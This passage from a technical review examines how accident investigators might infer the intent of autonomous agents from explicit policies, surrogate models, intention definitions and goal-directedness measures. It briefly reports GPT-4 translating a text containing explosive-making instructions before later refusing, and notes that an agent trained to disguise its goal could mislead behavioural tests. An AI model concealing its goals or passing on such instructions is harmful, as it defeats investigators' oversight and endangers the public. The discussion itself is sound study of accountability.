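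In the test of whole runs, the investigator can record for each run the agency of the first state where the two policies disagree, or 0 if they never do. The average of these numbers estimates an upper limit on the probability error. If a tenth of the runs contain a disagreement, and agency is 0.1 wherever the first one occurs, the limit is about 0.01 instead of 0.10.

Low agency is therefore less of a problem for a translation than for simulation. The random error of a simulation does not shrink when the agent has little influence, so dividing it by a small agency makes it large. A translation's error comes from wrong actions, which do less damage when the agent has little influence. If agency is about the same in the starting state and in the states where the policies first differ, agency cancels out, and the error in the quotient is at most D.

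In the invented example, the translation that is wrong in s1 reaches that state with probability 0.8, and agency there is 0.8. The limit is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which equals the difference between 0.72 and 0.08.

Farooq and Iqbal also checked how sensitive their results were to noise in the drones' actions. Their model makes each drone take the tree's action 94 percent of the time on average, and a random alternative otherwise, to reflect the tree's uncertainty. When they removed this noise, the collision probability changed from 0.3 to 0.25 percent, and none of the properties they list changed by more than half a percentage point. An investigator could add noise to a translation for the same purpose. But a real translation may always be wrong in the same few states, as in s1, whereas random noise causes occasional errors across many states.

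### Agents that choose at random

If the agent chooses at random, the worse of two translations can have the higher fidelity. Suppose that in one state the agent brakes with probability 0.95 and accelerates with probability 0.05. A translation that always brakes matches the agent's choice 95 percent of the time, while one that chooses with the agent's exact probabilities matches it only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of the time.

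*Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which replaces a language model agent with a much smaller program, compares the program's accuracy with the agent's consistency. The paper measures consistency by giving the agent the same information again and counting how often its new answer matches the recorded decision. This rate was about 94 percent in one of the two test conditions. The program's score is its accuracy divided by this rate, with every type of decision counting equally.

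This is a fairer measure of imitation, but it still gives a better score to the translation that always brakes. The bound requires a different definition of ε. In each state, the analyst takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's and the translation's action probabilities, then averages this over the states the agent visits. In the example, the error is 0.05 for the translation that always brakes and 0 for the exact copy.

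### States that ordinary runs miss

Most translations learn from the agent's ordinary behaviour, which reaches few of the states that matter in an accident. If a state occurs in one run in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 runs all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 runs. If the quotient depends on 100 such states, 1,000 runs miss 37 of them on average.

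Foster and colleagues prove that for any number of runs n, there are tasks with only two states and two candidate policies in which every imitation algorithm loses, on average, at least a constant times H/n in reward, even if it can query the agent for its action in every state it visits. A state that each run enters with probability 1/n is enough to cause such a loss. All n runs miss this state with probability about 0.37, and the algorithm then has to guess the agent's actions there for the remaining steps.

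The proof assumes that the algorithm always starts in the initial state and reaches other states only by chance. An analyst who can give the network any state could tell the two candidate policies apart with a single query, so choosing the state helps far more than collecting additional runs.

Counterfactual traces make the problem worse because some of their states may have zero probability under the agent's own policy, so no number of ordinary runs would include them.

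### Learning the wrong rule

A surrogate can also match the recordings for the wrong reason. Braking usually lasts several steps, so the brake light is already on in most recorded states where the car brakes. A decision tree with the brake light as an input may learn to brake whenever the light is on. It would then be right at almost every step but miss the start of braking, which is the decision an investigator cares about.

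de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this kind of mistake in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Giving the imitator more information could make it perform worse because it had more misleading signals to choose from. They corrected the mistake by running the imitator in the environment or querying the original agent, in cases chosen to separate the possible causes.

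Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for misleading variables by changing the system's starting state. Their method needs no queries to the original agent, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never removes a variable the agent uses. They tried it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a robot arm.

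Counterfactual traces are likely to expose such mistakes because they change one circumstance and keep the rest. If the truck was parked beside the crossing in every recorded approach, the recorded data alone cannot show whether the car slowed down for the truck or for the crossing. A surrogate that slows only for the truck would keep its speed in traces without the truck. If the real car slows for the crossing, the intention quotient computed from the surrogate on those traces would not describe the real car. The investigator can find out which one the car slows for by querying the network in a few states with and without the truck.

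### Measured accuracy in unfamiliar states

Few studies measure how accurate a translation remains outside the data it was fitted to. In the traffic simulations of Bewley and colleagues, recordings from the smallest track were not enough, but trees fitted to the largest track alone predicted the cars' actions well on the others. The variety of the recordings seems to matter more than whether the road is new.

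*DreamTest* (2026) is a testing tool that learns a joint model of an agent and its environment from the agent's training log, then simulates episodes in that model to predict where the agent will fail. On familiar kinds of test, the model accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the actions of a parking car, 79 percent for a walking humanoid and 64 percent for a car that drives by camera. The study gives no such figures for unfamiliar tests, but it reports how well the tool predicted failures in them.

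Each score in the table is the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen failing test above a randomly chosen passing one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Familiar tests | Unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parking car | 0.83 | 0.81 with starting positions outside the usual range; 0.63 with new parking slots |
| Walking humanoid | 0.81 | 0.78 for the most unusual fifth of starting heights; 0.77 for the most unusual twentieth |
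| Camera-driven car | 0.83 | 0.75 on the most winding fifth of roads |

For the parking car, new starting positions hardly affected the accuracy of the predictions, but new destinations made them little better than guessing. An investigator would therefore have to test a translation on the circumstances that the counterfactual traces change before relying on it for those traces.

The tool is unsuitable for computing the quotient even where its scores are good, because the scores measure whether it ranks tests correctly, not whether its probabilities are correct. The developers trained it on an artificially high share of failures and warn against reading its output as a probability. In the camera-driving task, the simulated car sometimes kept driving past the point where the real one crashed.

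A rough model can still help find rare states. The tool proposed 50 tests per agent, and the real agent then carried them out in its simulator. For the camera-driven car, an average of 12.2 of the 50 tests revealed a failure that was not in the log, compared with at most 0.7 for methods without a learned model. An investigator could use such a tool to find candidate scenes and then query the agent itself.

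Old logs may come from an earlier version of the agent that behaved differently. When the developers repeated 5,162 of the logged drives with the finished camera-driven agent, the outcome changed in 10 percent of them. Some outcomes changed by chance, and others changed because the agent was still learning when the log was made. A manufacturer's logs from before a software update would have the same weakness.

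### Gaps in models built from recordings

A model built by counting recorded behaviour needs a rule for situations missing from the data. Farooq and Iqbal used such a model for the drones surrounding the one under study. They sorted each drone's surroundings into 48 types and counted what happened in 1,000 runs. Four types never came up, and half of the others had 87 or fewer samples. They filled the gaps with a standard smoothing method, which assigns some probability to outcomes that are not in the data. They say their results do not cover starting positions unlike those in training, such as drones that begin in a cluster.

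They propose replacing each estimated probability with a range that reflects the number of samples, and having the model checker compute the worst case. By their estimate, this would raise the verified collision probability from 0.3 percent to about 0.8 percent. An investigator could do the same with a policy graph and report the quotient as a range. A type of situation with no samples would get the range from 0 to 1, which has the same effect as leaving the agent's choice open there.

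Collecting data from the states that matter most can make a model more accurate there and less accurate elsewhere. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes two learned models of a fluid heated from below, which forms circulating cells. A model fitted to the effects of random actions could not predict flows with two cells, because random actions rarely produce them. A second model, fitted to data from a controller trained alongside it, could predict these flows but was less accurate for the initial four-cell flow. Similarly, a model of a street fitted only to near-accidents could be wrong about the calm approach before them.

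### How the four approaches compare

All four approaches need an MDP to compute the highest and lowest probabilities, so the second column lists only the access to the agent that each approach needs. The guarantees in the first two rows assume that the MDP is correct. The second row also assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state.

| Approach | Access to the agent | Guarantee for the agent's probability of the event | Rare and counterfactual states |
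|---|---|---|---|
| Query every reachable state | Queries in any state | Exact within the model | Covers them if the search starts from the states on the traces |
| Query the states where the choice matters | Queries in any state | Lower and upper bounds, unless the analyst groups states into clusters | Leaves the choice open until the analyst queries them, so the bounds stay valid but may be wide |
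| Fit a simpler policy | Recorded states and actions, plus queries for interactive methods | None from fidelity alone in most cases; a limit on the error if tested on whole runs | Guesses from similar states and gives no warning when the guess is wrong |
| Build a model from traces | Recorded traces, usually with actions | None for the original agent | Has little or no data and relies on default values or open choices |

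An investigator who can query the agent can also combine approaches, for instance by using queries to correct a surrogate. If the investigator has only the traces, nothing in the table can replace queries, and the investigator may be able to report only that the quotient for a counterfactual trace lies somewhere between 0 and 1.

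## Whether an explicit policy can show intent

Even a perfect translation records only which action the agent takes in each state. Most definitions of intent also require a belief or an aim, and a table of states and actions contains neither. Whether the table can show intent depends on the definition and on what else the investigator can learn about the agent.

### A car that misreads speed limits

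Cano Córdoba describes a car whose perception confuses the numbers 30 and 80, so it accelerates to 80 where the limit is 30 km/h. The method may find evidence that the car speeds intentionally, although inspecting its internal beliefs might show that it is only trying to drive as fast as the limit allows. Cano Córdoba calls this an inherent limitation but still considers the result useful for accountability. To other road users, the speeding is a systematic flaw, not an accident, which makes it "functionally equivalent to intentional overspeeding".

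There are good practical reasons to accept conduct as enough to show intent. People on the street face the same danger whatever the reason for the speeding, and a trained network has no line of code where its intentions can be read. If conduct were not enough, a manufacturer could excuse almost any behaviour by pointing to an error in the software.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues open their 2023 paper by saying that accountability requires telling intentional outcomes apart from negligent designs and real accidents, and the method was meant to help do this. According to the thesis, manufacturers of intentionally harmful agents should reasonably meet a higher standard than those of negligent ones. A car that misreads signs looks like a negligent design, so treating it as intentional loses the distinction between intent and negligence. The repairs also differ, since a car that misreads signs needs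 a better sign reader and one that intends harm needs a different goal.

The two cars are equivalent only in some situations. Where the limit is 50, the faulty car obeys it but a habitual speeder does not. A car that deliberately speeds only in 30 zones is harder to tell from the faulty one, but the faulty car would slow down if an investigator supplied the limit through a digital map instead of a sign. If the MDP contains only the legal limit and not how the car learns of it, both cars have the same explicit policy and no calculation can distinguish them.

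### Three cars with the same policy

Another invented example shows how much a policy can leave open. A car approaches a junction where a pedestrian is crossing in the shade. If it drives fast, it hits the pedestrian with probability 0.9 and arrives early. If it drives slowly, it hits the pedestrian with probability 0.1 and arrives late. Three cars all drive fast:

- The courier recognises the pedestrian but cares only about arriving early.
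- The assailant drives fast in order to hit the pedestrian.
- The careless design fails to recognise people in the shade, because its makers never tested for that. It would slow down if it recognised them.

All three cars have an agency of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and an intention quotient of 1, which is evidence of intentional behaviour under the car study's thresholds. Any other measure computed only from the policy and the MDP would also be the same for all three.

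Cano Córdoba expects recklessness and negligence to produce middling quotients, as the reckless car did in the car study. A driver who wants to hit a pedestrian waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver ignores pedestrians. But the quotient reflects this difference only if the traces include enough situations in which the two drivers would act differently. A middling quotient can also have other causes, such as a car that has the goal of hitting pedestrians but gives more weight to another goal.

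The thesis follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in holding that an agent that intends an outcome must believe its actions are a good way to reach it. The analyst supplies the probabilities in the MDP, but the agent may have learned different ones.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a well-known story from philosophy. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

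Wrong beliefs can also hide an intention. If the assailant wrongly expects pedestrians to jump backwards, it will aim behind them and always miss, so its quotient for hitting them could be close to 0. Cano Córdoba allows for agents that fall somewhat short of the best policy because they learned in a slightly different MDP, but not for an error this large.

### Intention as the reason for acting

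Ward and colleagues define intention by asking why the agent preferred its action to an alternative. An agent intends an outcome if the alternative would have been just as good for it, had that outcome been guaranteed to follow from the alternative too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He would still want to start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

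In the formal definition, π is the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative and U the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the result is for it. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

where E is the expected value. The analyst fixes Y only in certain circumstances, and neither the set of outcomes nor the set of circumstances may be larger than necessary. This keeps side effects out. It also handles mixed motives, such as those of someone who donates to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, when no single reason would have been enough.

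The assailant at the junction values only hitting the pedestrian, which is worth 1. Driving fast is worth 0.9 and driving slowly 0.1. If the slow car were guaranteed to hit the pedestrian whenever the fast one would, driving slowly would also be worth 0.9, so the assailant intends the collision. The courier values only arriving early, so driving fast is worth 1 and driving slowly 0. Guaranteeing the collision would leave the value of driving slowly at 0, but guaranteeing an early arrival would raise it to 1. The courier therefore intends to arrive early, and the collision is a side effect. The careless design represents the junction without the pedestrian, so it cannot intend to hit one.

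This definition separates all three cars, but it uses each car's utility and beliefs, which an investigator usually doesn't know. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version based on behaviour. The investigator fixes an outcome in the real environment and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally after every possible change to its environment and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

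An investigator could test the courier by giving it so much time that it will arrive early at any speed. If it has even a slight reason to save fuel, it will then drive slowly, while the assailant will still drive fast. Keeping the chance of a collision the same at any speed is much harder. It would require a scene in which a slow car hits the pedestrian just as surely as a fast one, and a network that has never seen such a scene may do anything in it.

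An explicit policy is sometimes enough for the test. If the remaining time is a state variable, the policy already specifies what the car does when it has plenty of time, and a few queries in those states are enough. If none of the network's inputs reflect the change, its action stays the same whatever its goal, and the investigator would have to retrain it in the changed environment to see whether it adapts.

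Ward and colleagues apply the test to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers placed it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course and passed the test for intending to get the coin.

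They also tried the method on GPT-4 by changing one detail in a conversation. GPT-4 first told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help instead of taking aspirin. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the definition, this change meant that it had intended to make the user seek help. When told to get a user to say "banana", GPT-4 stopped trying once the user had said it, but kept trying after the user said "apple".

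In another conversation the test gave a doubtful result. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make this explosive. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. They also suggest that the new wording may have made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

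The same problem can arise with a car. An investigator who removes the parked truck to see how the car reacts also gives the car a clearer view of the pedestrian, so a change in its driving may reflect new information rather than a reason it already had. These experiments are also single examples, so they don't give an error rate for the test.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when this helps predict its behavior. They measure how much better an analyst can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

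The calculation has three steps in an MDP.

1. Choose a utility function U that represents the goal.
2. Compute a family of policies πβ that pursue U with different levels of competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it concentrates on the best actions.
3. Find the β whose policy predicts the agent's actions best, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

For an agent that always chooses among k actions, the score is

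MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ (ln πβ(a | s) − ln(1/k)) ]

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the paper's example, a mouse chooses between left and right, with cheese on one side. If it goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the score is 0.19. If it always goes to the cheese, the score is 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

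At the junction, all three cars score 0.69 both for the goal of hitting the pedestrian and for the goal of arriving early. Observing the cars in more situations can distinguish some of them. Suppose half of the cars' decisions are at the junction and half are on an empty road, where driving fast saves the same amount of time but there is no one to hit. The courier drives fast in both places. The assailant drives fast at the junction, a cautious car drives slowly there, and both choose at random on the empty road. The table gives the average score per decision.

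| Car | Goal of hitting the pedestrian | Goal of arriving early |
|---|---|---|
| Courier | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Assailant | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Cautious car | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The score for hitting the pedestrian is the same in all three rows, so an investigator who tests only that goal learns little. Comparing goals shows that wanting to arrive early explains the courier's behavior better than wanting to hit the pedestrian. The cautious car gets the same scores as the assailant because the measure treats avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that gives a negative score to policies that do worse than random at reaching the goal. An investigator of harm would need this variant, which changes the cautious car's scores to −0.35 and −0.13.

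The careless design drives fast on the empty road too, so it has the same scores as the courier. The measure does not use the car's beliefs, and adding more situations will help only if the car recognises the pedestrian in some of them.

When samples are scarce, this measure has an advantage over the quotient because the analyst can estimate it by averaging over recorded decisions, without knowing what the agent would have done in states it never visited. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that the analyst must also be able to run other policies in the environment. An MDP makes this possible.

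The measure was tested in a small grid with a cliff, where wind pushed the agent off course with probability 0.3. As the agent chose at random more often, from 10 to 90 percent of the time, its score for the environment's reward fell towards 0. In another experiment, the goal grew from one square to four. The score for an optimal policy fell because more policies did well on the easier task, so success was weaker evidence of a goal. When a neural network searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore explained its behaviour better than the real one.

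Given that result, an accident investigator who searches through enough possible goals may find one that fits an agent closely even though nobody gave it that goal. At the extreme, any deterministic policy is perfectly directed at taking its own actions. The score also depends on how much time the agent spends in each state, so two policies that differ only in the first state can receive very different scores. A single translation error in that state could therefore change the score greatly.

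### Legal definitions and agents without a world model

Criminal law usually ranks harm by the actor's state of mind, from intention through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that many common law countries leave "intent" undefined and trust jurors to know what it means. They discuss a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of causing an outcome if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

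Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free agent can intend outcomes, even though it seems unable to meet the condition about belief. Such an agent learns by trial and error and has no model for predicting what its actions will do. In their account, its reward function takes the place of a desire. During training, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward, and this link between experience and action takes the place of belief. They add that people also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time.

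They concede that this may stretch the word "belief" too far, and propose judging the agent together with its training environment. An investigator would then need the policy, the reward function, and the training data or simulator. These might reveal a lack of pedestrians in the shade in the training scenes for the careless design, or a reward for collisions in the case of the assailant. The CoinRun agent is a reason for caution, though, because it was rewarded for collecting the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

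Duff also proposed a test of failure, under which people intend the effects without which they would consider their action a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest adapting it to agents that have a value function, an estimate of the reward they can still expect. If the pedestrian steps back in time, the assailant's estimate should drop sharply, while the courier's should barely change. The test would take only two evaluations of the value function per scene, before and after the pedestrian steps back. Nobody seems to have tried it on a trained driving agent.

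How much of this matters depends on the legal standard. Ward and colleagues cover only direct intent, which requires that the agent wants the outcome. Some standards also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain to follow. For example, someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the plane's insurance indirectly intends the passengers' deaths. Under that standard, the courier could be held as responsible as the assailant if a collision was nearly certain and the courier's software predicted it. The investigator would then have to show knowledge, but would not have to show a wish to cause harm.

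Negligence depends even less on the agent's mind, because the law compares the conduct with that of a reasonable person. An explicit policy is well suited to this comparison. If a reasonable driver would slow down at the junction, the investigator can use the MDP to compute the probability of a collision for that driver (0.1) and for the agent (0.9). The comparison does not establish whether the manufacturer should have noticed the fault.

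Ashton and Franklin object to relying on negligence alone. Some acts, such as deception or pricing meant to drive a competitor out of business, are wrong only because of the intent behind them. If nobody can establish an algorithm's intent, laws against such acts cannot be enforced.

### Recovering beliefs from choices

An investigator might try to work out an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that this is possible for agents that can pursue many different goals. The paper derives a model of the world from the agent's policy and goals, whereas planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model.

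An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities it acts on. Suppose an investigator lets a car choose between two targets for its next 100 attempts to brake on a wet road. It can aim to slow down at least 60 times or fewer than 60 times. A competent car chooses the target it is more likely to reach. The investigator can vary the threshold to find the point where the car switches targets, which indicates the success rate for braking implied by its choices.

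The proof requires a fully observed Markov process and an agent that comes close to the best possible performance on a large set of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) adds that the original result assumes a deterministic agent and a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where greater depth means planning further ahead, the error in the recovered probabilities is of order 1/√n. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes goals a hundred times as deep. The 2026 paper extends the result to stochastic agents and partially observed environments, and shows that less capable agents also contain enough information for a model.

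This does not help much with the car in the accident. A driving network usually accepts only a destination as a goal, so the investigator cannot offer it such choices. A language model agent that follows instructions is a better candidate, but estimating each probability takes many queries, and a slow agent can answer only a few hundred in a week.

The theorem is also poorly suited to investigating error, because its guarantee of an accurate model depends on the agent being good at reaching its goals. A car that misreads speed limits would fail at goals that depend on them, so the guarantee would not apply to its beliefs about speed limits. The procedure might still estimate what the car acts as if it believes, but with no bound on the estimate's error.

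Even a successfully recovered world model may not be what a court would call a belief. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators. Here, the term means only that someone can calculate transition probabilities from the agent's choices. The agent does not have to represent those probabilities anywhere.

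### Plans inside the network

Some agents plan before they act, and an investigator with access to their internal computation can read the plan. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) measured how much this access helps predict behaviour. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA does not seem to plan.

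For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network on up to 50,000 recorded steps to predict the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy was 40 percent when the network was given only the current state and action, and 87 percent when it was also given MuZero's plan. The gains for Thinker were similar. For DRC and IMPALA, adding the activity of the agent's neurons improved accuracy only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether this activity contained plans or just described the puzzle in a form that was easier to learn from.

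Another test was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these predictions, probably because the square had no effect on the reward and the agents could ignore it. Similarly, if pedestrians had no effect on the reward used to train a car, its network may contain little information about them. That would be evidence that the car did not aim to hit them, but it could support a finding of negligence.

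Chung and colleagues predicted the behaviour of DRC and IMPALA better by running them in an accurate learned model of the game than by reading their networks. These predictions were even better than those from the explicit planners' plans. When the researchers made the learned model less accurate, for instance by shrinking it or by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves, action predictions based on plans were more robust. Neither approach was consistently more robust for predicting visits to the blue square.

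An investigator who has a good MDP and an explicit policy therefore gains little from using the agent's plan as a forecast. MuZero, for example, plans again at every step, so it may never carry out the plan it had a moment earlier. The plan is useful because it shows what the agent expected. If the courier's plan included the collision, its software predicted the harm, whereas the careless design did not predict it if its plan showed an empty junction. But a plan does not show which predicted outcome the agent was trying to reach, so the courier and the assailant could have the same plan. To tell them apart, the investigator would also have to see how each planner valued the collision.

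All of this requires an agent that plans in a readable form. MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend their measure to goals defined over a network's internal activity, which could reveal aims that an analyst would not think to test from behaviour alone. In 2024 they thought the reverse engineering of networks was still at an early stage.

### Questioning the program

Judson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the intention quotient, examine the decision program itself. Their 2024 papers, *"Put the Car on the Stand"* and *soid*, use logical solvers to answer questions about what a program would do in actual and counterfactual situations. According to Cano Córdoba, the quotient explains behaviour with a model built from outside, while Judson and colleagues look for the explanation in the agent's own reasoning.

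A solver of this kind treats the program as a set of logical conditions and searches for inputs that satisfy them. An investigator could ask whether there is any pedestrian position between 5 and 20 metres ahead at which the car would have accelerated. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists, so a single question covers every state that fits the description, instead of the one state covered by a query to the network.

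This could supply the missing belief for the car that misreads signs. If the program stores the recognised limit in a variable, the investigator can check whether the car ever drives faster than that limit. If it never does, the car was obeying the limit it had read. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking has no such variable, and an exact search through a large network can take too long. The investigator also needs the program itself, so this does not work with only logs or an agent that only answers queries.

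An agent trained to disguise its goal could still mislead any test that relies on its behaviour.

### Checking a measure against known goals and human judgment

The evidence for all these measures comes mainly from examples where the researchers knew the answer or thought it obvious, such as the handwritten cars in the car study. A stronger test would use many trained agents with known goals, but CoinRun shows that the training reward does not determine which goal an agent learns.

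Belief-desire-intention agents, which researchers have built since the 1980s and 1990s, could help test these measures because they store their goals and beliefs explicitly. According to the thesis, anyone can read their intentions from the program. Researchers could give such agents different aims and false beliefs, write out their policies and check how often each measure identifies the stored intention. The test should include pairs like the courier and the assailant. The quotient would fail on these pairs by construction, and their frequency in realistic scenes would show how serious the problem is.

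The other standard is human judgment. The thesis calls for comparing it with the quotient but does not do so. Ashton and Franklin report that in their experiments, unpublished at the time, people ascribed intent to algorithms in much the same way as to humans. This suggests the comparison is feasible.

Human judgments are also biased. Ashton and Franklin mention the Knobe effect as the best-known example, in which people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is helpful. People might therefore judge that the courier hit the pedestrian on purpose, which would agree with the quotient but not with Ward and colleagues' definition. An experiment could show people each scene with and without information about what the car had recognised. If learning that the car had not recognised the pedestrian changed their verdict on the careless design, a measure based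 only on the policy could not match both sets of answers.
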